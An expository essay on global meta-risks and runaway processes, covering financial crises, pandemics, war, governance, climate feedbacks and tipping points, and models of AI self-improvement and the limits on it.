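The 2008 crisis would count as a meta-risk only if it had made many kinds of disaster more likely, and an outbreak in one city is too little to show that. The crisis also led the leaders of the 20 largest economies to begin holding regular summits, and regulators to make banks hold more capital, which should make another crisis of the same kind less likely. On this evidence, the crisis was systemic but not a meta-risk.

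A financial crisis worse than that of 2008 could be a meta-risk. The Great Depression of the 1930s helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, and the war they started affected almost every other risk of the time. In 2008 governments rescued the banks, and the slump was shallower. The comparison suggests that a financial crisis becomes a meta-risk when it changes who governs and how they treat other countries.

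### COVID-19

COVID-19 affected more risks than the financial crisis did, and faster. Hospitals full of COVID patients had less room for other patients. Clinics gave fewer children their routine vaccines in 2020 and 2021, which left more of them vulnerable to measles. Countries closed their borders and locked down separately, and Stauffer and colleagues think poor information sharing helped the virus spread. Some risks fell, including influenza, which almost vanished in the winter of 2020–21 because people stayed apart.

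Much of this faded within about three years. Influenza returned once people mixed again, and childhood vaccination partly recovered. New vaccine technology has lasted longer and should help against future epidemics. The loss of trust may also persist, but it is hard to separate from political quarrels that had already begun.

Pamlin and Armstrong argue that the effects of a pandemic should fade because it kills people but leaves power stations, farms and ecosystems intact. They put the chance of a pandemic severe enough to start a collapse of civilisation at 5 percent over a century, but the chance that one would end civilisation for good at one in a million. They also put the chance of a nuclear war severe enough to start a collapse at 5 percent, but the chance that one would end civilisation for good at one in 20,000, which is 50 times the figure for pandemics. These are rough estimates,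 offered mainly so that others would improve on them, but the reason for the difference is plausible.

By this test, COVID-19 was a meta-risk for two or three years. It changed many other risks at once, enough that governments reordered their budgets. For planning over the next 50 years, another pandemic is a greater concern than what remains of COVID-19. People differ widely on how soon to expect one. In the UN survey, 41 percent of respondents thought a new pandemic would do serious harm between 2025 and 2031, while infectious diseases ranked 27th out of 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's two-year outlook.

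### Great-power war

A war between great powers would affect even more risks, and some of the effects might be permanent. Stauffer and colleagues describe how war between states displaces people, destroys infrastructure and interrupts health care, which slows recovery even after the fighting stops. It can also lead to a nuclear exchange, and smoke from burning cities could then block enough sunlight to starve up to 5 billion people. The agencies that protect forests and water may also break down, which Stauffer and colleagues consider among the hardest kinds of damage to repair.

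The two world wars show how much the duration of a war's effects on other risks can vary. In 1918, crowded camps and troopships helped spread an influenza pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, more than had died in battle. It was over within a few years. The Second World War led to the atomic bomb, and the danger from nuclear weapons remains more than 80 years after the war ended. The war also reduced some risks. It sped up the mass production of penicillin, and the victors founded the United Nations.

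How much of this was due to the war itself is debatable. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. But without the war, it might have taken longer, giving governments more time to agree on limits. The influenza virus would also have existed without the First World War, though it might have spread more slowly.

Great-power war meets the test more clearly than COVID-19 or the 2008 crisis, even after a generous discount for what would have happened anyway. It affects disease, hunger, the environment and weapons technology. Ord's estimate that it accounts for about a tenth of existential risk over the century is a rough guess, but the mechanisms behind it are well known.

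### Failing global governance

Weak governance is harder to judge because examples, though easy to find, are difficult to interpret. Stauffer and colleagues link each of ten past disasters to a failure of governance. In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, weak surveillance and slow recognition by the World Health Organization and the affected countries contributed to more than 11,000 deaths. At Fukushima in 2011, poor communication between regulators, the government and the plant's operator made the nuclear accident worse.

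These cases show that governance matters for many kinds of disaster, but they are not evidence of a single process, since Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, had nothing to do with Ebola. Stauffer and colleagues also chose the disasters to illustrate failures, so we cannot use their list to estimate how often good governance prevents a disaster or how often one happens despite it.

A narrower candidate is the loss of cooperation between great powers. Stauffer and colleagues say that distrust during the Cold War (1947–1991) hindered joint work on shared dangers such as the spread of nuclear weapons and environmental damage. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and helped to eradicate smallpox. Distrust made cooperation harder but did not end it, so its effect on other risks was probably smaller than the hostility between the two blocs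 would suggest.

The effect faded after 1991 but has since returned. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong thought that a full-scale nuclear war between America and Russia had probably become less likely. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum described a retreat from international cooperation and a decline in trust that made conflict more likely.

A second narrow candidate is the loss of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its basic tasks. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2024 study by Dal Prá and colleagues in which 32 scientists chose the loss of state capacity as one of 15 neglected global risks from 96 suggestions. They were concerned that rising debt, falling trust and political instability leave governments less able to respond to catastrophes.

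Such a decline can be a meta-risk without being a systemic risk. A government that cuts its staff by 3 percent a year might never see a ministry break down suddenly or a failure spread from one ministry to another. After ten years, though, it would have about a quarter fewer disease inspectors, bank examiners and dam engineers, which would make epidemics, bank failures and floods more dangerous.

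War, pandemics and debt in turn weaken governments, as the arrows on Pamlin and Armstrong's map indicate. A weak government lets an epidemic spread, the epidemic drains the government's budget, and the government is weaker when the next epidemic comes. If each round does more damage than the last, the decline becomes a runaway process.

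## Checking whether global warming can run away

Global warming also amplifies itself, and climate scientists can estimate how strongly. A warmer planet loses snow and ice that reflect sunlight, and its air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. If these feedbacks were strong enough, warming would continue even after people stopped emitting greenhouse gases.

### The feedback formula

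If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. Now suppose that every degree of warming causes another 0.6°C. The initial 1.2°C leads to 0.72°C more, which leads to another 0.43°C, and so on. The additions shrink, and they sum to a finite total:

final warming = initial warming ÷ (1 − f) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 3°C

The feedback factor, f, is the extra warming that each degree of warming causes. "Climate sensitivity" is the final warming from a doubling of CO2. According to *Parameter estimation for computationally intensive nonlinear regression* (2009), the Charney Report, an American assessment from 1979, described this relation between feedback and sensitivity.

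The same change in f matters much more when f is already high:

| Feedback factor f | Final warming from doubled CO2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3°C |
| 0.7 | 4°C |
| 0.8 | 6°C |
| 0.9 | 12°C |
| 0.95 | 24°C |

Raising the feedback factor f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C of warming, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6°C. If f reaches 1, warming runs away, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

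This is why uncertainty about f gives estimates of warming a long upper tail, with very high warming more likely than a symmetrical range would suggest. *Climate Stability and Policy* (2008) reports that Roe and Baker, who made the argument well known in 2007, used an average f of 0.65 with a typical standard deviation of 0.13. The average gives 3.4°C of warming. Lowering f by one standard deviation reduces this by 0.9°C, to 2.5°C, while raising it by the same amount adds about 2°C, bringing it to 5.5°C. Roe and Baker also found that learning more about the individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range.

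Part of the tail comes from using a bell curve for f. With Roe and Baker's numbers, the curve gives f about a 0.4 percent chance of being 1 or more, where the formula breaks down. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) objects that the formula holds only for small changes. In climate models whose feedbacks change strength as the planet warms, the predicted warming doesn't shoot up as f nears 1. The upper tail is still longer than the lower one, but we can't work out its length from the formula alone.

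Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, note that some model runs have produced climate sensitivities above 10°C, which do not fit what we know about the Earth's past climates. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, put the likely sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C or more and say it could exceed 4.5°C. A sensitivity of 2.5°C implies an f of 0.52, and 4.5°C implies 0.73. If we also count slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation, they think sensitivity may approach 8°C, which implies an f of 0.85. That much warming would be terrible, but f would still be below 1.

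### Why the Earth is unlikely to become another Venus

In a true runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate. Normally, a warming planet sends more heat to space, which eventually stops the warming. But water vapour can make the air so opaque that heat escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, and that layer stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. The planet then cannot send out more than about 300 watts per square metre. If it absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps warming until the surface reaches about 1,100°C, which is hot enough to radiate at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

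Venus, which gets nearly twice as much sunlight as the Earth, probably had a runaway greenhouse. The Earth absorbs only about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, which is below the runaway limit. Goldblatt and Watson expect it to reach that limit in around 2 billion years, as the Sun brightens.

Adding CO2 does not bring the Earth much closer to the limit. CO2 traps heat, so the surface has to be warmer to send 240 watts to space, but the planet still absorbs only 240 watts. To reach the lowest estimate of the limit, 285 watts, the Earth would have to absorb 45 watts more, which means reflecting 16 percent of sunlight instead of 30 percent. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that removing every low cloud would add 25 watts and turning all land into darker ocean would add 5, so the two together would fall 15 watts short.

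They still don't completely rule out a runaway, because scientists understand little about clouds and humidity in very hot air. They are more worried about a "moist greenhouse", a stable but far hotter climate in which water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere. One 1986 estimate is that this would take more than 10,000 parts per million of CO2. The level in 2024 was 422.5, and burning all conventional fossil fuels would probably not raise it to 10,000.

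The climate scientist James Hansen disagreed in 2009, writing that burning all the oil, gas and coal, and then the tar sands and tar shale, would make a Venus-like runaway "a dead certainty". But in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), he and his co-authors found that no plausible amount of human-made greenhouse gas could cause one. They thought people could still cause a "low-end" runaway, in which ice sheets disintegrate and frozen methane melts.

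This second use of the word causes a lot of confusion. The full title of *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) ends with the claim that a runaway greenhouse scenario is "still possible". The paper uses the term for warming that releases more CO2 from natural stores, and it describes even the moist greenhouse as unlikely.

### Warming that continues because emissions do

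People also use "runaway" to mean that nobody is stopping the warming. Energy-related CO2 emissions reached a record 37.8 billion tonnes in 2024. Ripple and colleagues estimate that the planet is now warming by about 0.31°C per decade, up from 0.05°C in the middle of the 20th century.

Faster warming is not necessarily self-sustaining. Some of the acceleration comes from cleaner air, because the particles in air pollution reflect sunlight and had been offsetting part of the warming. Ripple and colleagues suspect that feedbacks also contribute, including reduced carbon absorption by land and changes in clouds.

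A better test is whether warming would continue if emissions stopped. Most climate models suggest that the temperature would roughly level off for decades after net CO2 emissions reach zero, because the oceans would go on absorbing heat and carbon. Warming therefore still depends on continued emissions. Rockström (2025), in *Diagnosing earth's tipping points*, agrees that the Earth still has feedbacks that dampen warming, but fears that damage to forests and other natural carbon stores is weakening them.

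### Parts of the climate that can run away

A feedback too weak to cause runaway warming across the whole planet can still cause runaway change in one place. The surface of Greenland's ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past some point, the ice would keep shrinking even if the climate stopped warming.

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) calls a part of the climate that can do this a "tipping element". For a time, each change in the element causes a further change at least as large, as if the local f had reached 1. This ends when the element settles into a new state, such as Greenland without an ice sheet.

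Most feedbacks never get that strong. Arctic summer sea ice, for example, uncovers darker water as it melts, but open water loses heat quickly in winter. The ice therefore shrinks roughly in line with emissions and would stop shrinking if warming stopped.

The 2022 study lists 16 tipping elements. The table gives the main ones, with the study's estimates of how much warming since pre-industrial times would tip each one, how long the change would take, and how much it would warm or cool the planet. The values for coral reefs and the upper end of Greenland's range are from 2025.

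| Part of the climate | Threshold and range (°C) | Years to change | Effect on global temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs die | 1.2 (1–1.5) | 10 | almost none |
| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5 (0.8–3.4) | 10,000 | +0.13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5 (1–3) | 2,000 | +0.05 |
| Permafrost thaws abruptly in places | 1.5 (1–2.3) | 200 | +0.04 per degree of warming by 2100, +0.11 by 2300 |
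| Deep mixing stops in the Labrador Sea | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 | −0.5 |
| Mountain glaciers disappear | 2 (1.5–3) | 200 | +0.08 |
| East Antarctic ice below sea level collapses | 3 (2–6) | 2,000 | +0.05 |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5 (2–6) | 100 | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Northern permafrost collapses | 4 (3–6) | 50 | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation collapses | 4 (1.4–8) | 50 | −0.5 |
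| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 7.5 (5–10) | over 10,000 | +0.6 |

Scientists are more certain about some rows than others. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) reports high confidence that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets can tip, but only medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation can. It also reports that permafrost probably tips region by region rather than across the world at once. These ratings concern whether a system can tip, not whether it will.

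### Where the main elements stand now

Of the climate's tipping systems, coral reefs have gone furthest. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that live inside them and may die. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts global warming at about 1.4°C and concludes that warm-water reefs are already passing their threshold. The bleaching of 2023–25 was the worst on record. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, add that 2024 was a full year above 1.5°C, the top of the range for the reefs' threshold. According to Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth's First Climate 'Tipping Point,' Scientists Say*, saving reefs on a meaningful scale would require cooling the planet to about 1°C above pre-industrial levels. But losing the reefs barely affects global temperature, so it doesn't make runaway warming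 more likely.

Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022. Armstrong McKay and colleagues' 2025 review describes a model by Höning and colleagues in which the ice sheet takes tens of thousands of years to regrow fully once its south has lost enough ice to raise sea level by 0.4 metres. Full regrowth in the model also requires less greenhouse gas in the air than before industrialisation. In another model, by Petrini and colleagues, nearly all the ice melts only once warming reaches 3.2 to 3.4°C, which is why the range in the table is now wider.

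Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground that lies below sea level and slopes down inland. As the edge retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster, so the retreat speeds up. Hill and colleagues found in 2023 that glaciers on the Amundsen Sea had not yet passed the point of no return, but Bett and colleagues found in 2024 that they may have. Armstrong McKay and colleagues now doubt that even 1°C of warming is safe for this ice sheet in the long run, and suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5°C. Some recent work suggests that tall cliffs at the ice's edge are less prone to rapid collapse than scientists had feared.

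The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is harder to judge. It carries warm water north, where the water cools, becomes denser and sinks. Rain and meltwater make the sea less salty and so less dense, which slows the sinking. A slower current brings less salt north, which slows the sinking further. The University of Exeter report now puts the likely threshold at around 2°C, half the central estimate from 2022, and does not rule out a collapse at today's temperature. It says there are too few models and observations to tell how likely a collapse is. Some reconstructions show the AMOC weakening by about 15 percent over 50 years, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has low confidence in the historical trend.

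The Amazon's threshold depends on deforestation as well as temperature. The forest recycles about a third of the region's rain, so cutting down trees dries out the trees that remain. People had cleared about 17 percent of the forest by 2022. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think 1.5°C of warming could be enough to cause widespread dieback if deforestation continues, compared with 3.5°C without deforestation.

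### How one element can tip another

A cascade happens when one element's change pushes another over its threshold. Simple models of cascades often describe each element by a single number x, which is −1 while the element is intact and 1 once it has tipped. It changes according to an equation like this:

τ × (rate of change of x) = x − x³ + w + n

Here w is the push from global warming, n is the push from other elements that have tipped, and τ sets how slowly the element responds. With no push, x can rest at either −1 (intact) or 1 (tipped). When w + n exceeds about 0.385, the intact state no longer exists, so x moves to the tipped state and stays there even if the push later falls to zero.

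Suppose w grows in proportion to warming and an element has a threshold of 4°C, where w reaches 0.385. If another element tips and adds a push of 0.1 (an invented figure), warming only has to supply the remaining 0.285, which lowers the threshold to about 3°C. A link of −0.1, from an element whose collapse has a stabilising effect, would raise the threshold to about 5°C.

Parts of the climate system affect one another through water, heat and carbon. Ripple and colleagues describe one possible chain in which meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, the weaker AMOC shifts tropical rain away from parts of the Amazon, and the dying forest releases carbon that warms the planet further. But an AMOC collapse might help the southern Amazon, and meltwater from West Antarctica might stabilise the AMOC. The University of Exeter report assesses 20 links and finds most of them destabilising, with the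 AMOC involved in 45 percent.

Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes a 2024 modelling study of Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon. The study found a high risk that at least one of the four would tip if warming did not return below 1.5°C. This result depends on how strong the modellers assume the links between these systems to be, and nobody has measured most of those links. When the 2022 estimates came out, Armstrong McKay called for a deeper analysis in the Potsdam Institute's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022), and researchers planned a systematic comparison of models.

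### How much warming a cascade could add

If people held their own contribution to warming at 2°C permanently, then on the table's central estimates, Greenland, West Antarctica and the mountain glaciers would eventually add about 0.26°C. Abrupt permafrost thaw would add about 0.2°C by 2300, and gradual thaw, which has no threshold, about twice as much. Together, these would add nearly 0.9°C. The extra warmth would thaw more permafrost and bring East Antarctica's low-lying ice to its threshold, so total warming would end up slightly above 3°C.

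The chain would probably stop there, because the next large source of warming, the Amazon, has a central threshold estimate of 3.5°C. Most of the extra degree of warming would take centuries or millennia. By 2100, permafrost would add about 0.2°C and the ice sheets hardly anything.

This sum is rough. It leaves out the cooling of up to 0.5°C that a change in the Labrador Sea could bring, and the carbon that the oceans would keep absorbing. It also leaves out deforestation and the links between elements, which could add to the warming. If the true thresholds are near the bottom of their ranges, the Amazon and East Antarctica's low-lying ice would begin to change at 2°C, and the chain would be longer.

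### Is there a threshold for the whole planet?

Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, proposed that feedbacks might push the planet over a threshold beyond which it would keep warming even as people reduced emissions. Under this "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis, the planet would end up much hotter than in any warm period between ice ages in the past 1.2 million years. It would settle into this new state, as Greenland would on a smaller scale, rather than boil like Venus.

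Ripple and colleagues, who include three of the 2018 authors, distinguish a "hothouse trajectory" from a "hothouse state". The state, with seas many metres higher, may be far in the future, but people could commit the planet to the trajectory much sooner. They estimate that current commitments would lead to peak warming of about 2.8°C by 2100, and that ten of the 16 tipping elements could raise global temperature. They acknowledge that scientists cannot say precisely whether we are close to such a threshold.

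There are good reasons to doubt that one exists. The largest ice sheets take thousands of years to melt and would add little warming. Reefs and glaciers matter to the people who depend on them but hardly affect the global average temperature, and two of the fastest changes, in the Labrador Sea and the AMOC, would lower it. For a chain reaction, each element must warm the planet enough, or affect neighbouring elements strongly enough, to tip the next, and nobody has shown that this happens on a planetary scale. Swinda Falkena, a climate researcher who reviewed the 2025 assessment, told Eos that a hothouse trajectory is unlikely, though plausible enough to deserve the world's concern.

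One reply is that the ice sheets would melt faster in a hotter world. The 2022 study estimates that with enough warming, Greenland's ice sheet could melt in about 1,000 years and West Antarctica's in 500. In a comparison of 16 ice models by Seroussi and colleagues, described in the 2025 assessment, Antarctic ice loss raised sea level by up to 4.4 metres by 2300 under high emissions.

Climate models may also be too stable. The IPCC has judged that they tend to make the AMOC steadier than observations suggest, and they leave out rapid melting from Greenland. Ripple and colleagues add that if climate sensitivity is at the high end, the same emissions would cause more warming, which would cross more thresholds.

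These replies show that the risk could be greater than the central estimates suggest, but they do not establish that a planetary threshold exists. The evidence is much stronger for further warming that people would find hard to reverse than for warming that would continue by itself until Earth became a hothouse. Even without such a threshold, losing a reef or a rainforest can make hunger and conflict more likely.

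Much of this depends on how long the planet stays too warm. The University of Exeter report expects warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years. Slow-changing systems such as ice sheets can survive a temporary overshoot of their thresholds if temperatures come down soon enough, so the number of decades or centuries the warmth lasts matters more for them than the peak temperature. The peak matters most for fast-changing systems such as coral reefs, which may not survive even a short overshoot. Bringing temperatures back down would mean removing CO2 from the air, and carbon from thawing permafrost would add to the amount people had to remove.

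## Checking whether AI self-improvement can run away

The test for warming was whether it would continue if people stopped emitting. The matching test for AI is whether its capability would keep growing faster and faster if people stopped adding researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. The outside inputs stop growing, but they don't disappear. Somebody still has to supply and pay for electricity, so people could in principle switch the process off, which nobody can do to a melting ice sheet.

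Many people call the loop "recursive self-improvement". According to a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the phrase has caused a lot of confusion. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for research that runs without humans or for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Almost every technology has some feedback; for example, people use computers to design computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that we can't infer how fast anything will grow just from the existence of a feedback loop.

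### From Good's argument to models of growth

In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good took for granted that the machines would get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements got harder to find, and he ignored how long each round takes.

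Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes an early attempt to estimate the timing of runaway self-improvement. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If speed first doubles in two years, the AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. His model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up their pace.

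Several current models start instead from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth, in which ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. AI could change this because better AI also adds to the supply of researchers. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the idea to software alone. They suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. This lets them leave out the slowest part of the loop, building chip factories, and ask whether better software could be enough for self-improvement to run away.

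They explain it with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two. The pair then need three months if the next doubling takes six papers, or a month and a half if it takes three. Progress slows down if each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the last, and speeds up if it needs less than twice as much.

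### The rule for doubling times

Research returns, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input is all the research ever done on the subject. Doubling efficiency once therefore takes 1/r doublings of this input, so the input grows by a factor of q = 2^(1/r).

Suppose the research done so far comes to 1 unit. The next doubling of efficiency takes the total from 1 to q, which is q − 1 units of new work. The doubling after that takes the total from q to q², which is q × (q − 1) units, or q times as much. But efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do q times the work in q/2 times the time:

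length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

In this example, the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.25, the ratio is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling is 13 percent shorter than the last, at 6 months, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and so on. These lengths add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so in the model infinitely many doublings finish within that time. If r is 0.8, the ratio is 2^0.25, or 1.19, so each doubling is 19 percent longer than the last, at 6 months, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 and so on.

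| Research returns r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until the series ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 98 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 |

When r is above 1, the infinite series adds up to a finite length of time, just as the one in the climate feedback formula adds up to a finite amount of warming.

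The two worked cases would be hard to tell apart at first. Software becomes four times as efficient after 11 months if r is 1.25 and after 13 months if r is 0.8. After 44 months, software is 32 times as efficient as at the start in the slower case and more than a million times as efficient in the faster one.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. They thought this was roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress at the time, but in their example the systems could already do all of AI research.

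### Why real limits stop the series

Software efficiency has a limit. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie just above the first systems able to automate AI research. Humans were the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but they are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Eth and Davidson also estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in 2025 already used close to 100 times as many. If those estimates are roughly right, AI could learn far more efficiently than it does.

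Solomonoff's series reaches infinity only because the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero length. In his paper for Forethought, Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. He shows that if this time has a minimum above zero, growth cannot reach infinity by any date, however much each round adds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but Ord thinks that improving this software alone would soon stop helping.

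A minimum generation time changes the worked example less than one might hope. Suppose r is 1.25, building and testing a successor takes at least a month, and each successor is at most twice as efficient as the system that built it. The doublings shorten as before until about month 39, when each takes a month and software is about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then doubles every month, reaching about a million times its starting level by month 46, when the original series would have ended.

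Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles at a faster steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. That ceiling could be the best possible design, or much lower if training data run out or the starting design has flaws that the systems cannot fix.

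Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though it may still be unable to do other kinds of work.

(Ord uses the letter r for something else, the power to which capability is raised in his growth equation. In the simplest case, his r equals 2 − 1/r in Eth and Davidson's sense, so 1.25 becomes 1.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.75. Both versions have their dividing line at 1.)

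### Published estimates of r

To estimate r from the past, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson take a median improvement of 28 percent a year and growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. They ask readers to take this figure with an especially large grain of salt. The other estimates they collected come from the research group Epoch:

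| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (dividing up limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant field because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models. Its estimated r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of these estimates does not show whether the true value is above or below 1. Epoch's early, unpublished work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

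Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after a model's main training might double r, and that gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it runs, might double it again, so they raised their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because researchers made the past gains while computing power was growing quickly, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 29 percent less time. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, that hardware stays fixed and that people do not prevent it.

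All of these adjustments are guesses, and any one changes r by more than the gap between 1.4 and 1. The underlying data are weak too. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting paper authors, which counts a famous professor and a new student equally. It also measured how efficiently people could train the systems, while the rule for doubling times depends on how efficiently they can run them.

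Later work has provided little independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the explosion in more detail, adding the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. But both this paper and Eth and Davidson's rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so agreement between them is only weak evidence.

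For language models, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort, counting both staff and chips, also triples, which gives an r of 1. They also list other published estimates of algorithmic progress. Tenfold progress a year would raise r to 2.1, and 2.5-fold progress would lower it to 0.8. The published evidence is therefore consistent with either a runaway process or one that slows down.

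### What could slow the loop down

**Computing power for experiments.** Testing ideas in AI research requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a million AI researchers had only as many chips as a thousand human researchers use, they would spend much of their time waiting for results.

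Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from test runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments by catching errors beforehand and stopping failed ones early. But Eth and Davidson concede that using less computing power per experiment helps less if only large experiments are informative. Once the best models are far ahead, researchers may learn little about the next one by testing a small, outdated model.

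There is some evidence for this worry. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability would equal computing power times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency beyond the amount of computing power would be useless. With 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 would double capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 would add nothing until somebody bought more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

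**Training time.** Training a leading model can take months, however quickly AI researchers think of improvements. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit into eight. But gains used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable, so r has to be high enough to allow for both. Davidson estimated that the need for retraining would make the step from automated research to far superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

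Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers can gain from filtering out bad text only once. But AI systems could help write practice problems for later models, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

The acceleration might be narrow, with AI getting better and better at writing efficient code but not at diagnosing patients or running a company. Even within AI research, one part that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. If training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the easy part is finished.

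**Judging which ideas are good.** METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each one percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the code further, but they made only small contributions. The models started from highly optimised code, so the easy gains were probably gone.

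*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers think that agents so far find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, the agents' contribution could look impressive at first and then dwindle. But there are signs that their judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, the best model did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

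Even a small share of tasks that only humans can do can limit how much AI speeds up research. Eth and Davidson note that once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can all focus on the last 5 percent, which then gets 20 times as much attention. Until AI can do those tasks too, research can speed up by about 20 times at most, however fast AI does its share.

### How much AI research AI now does

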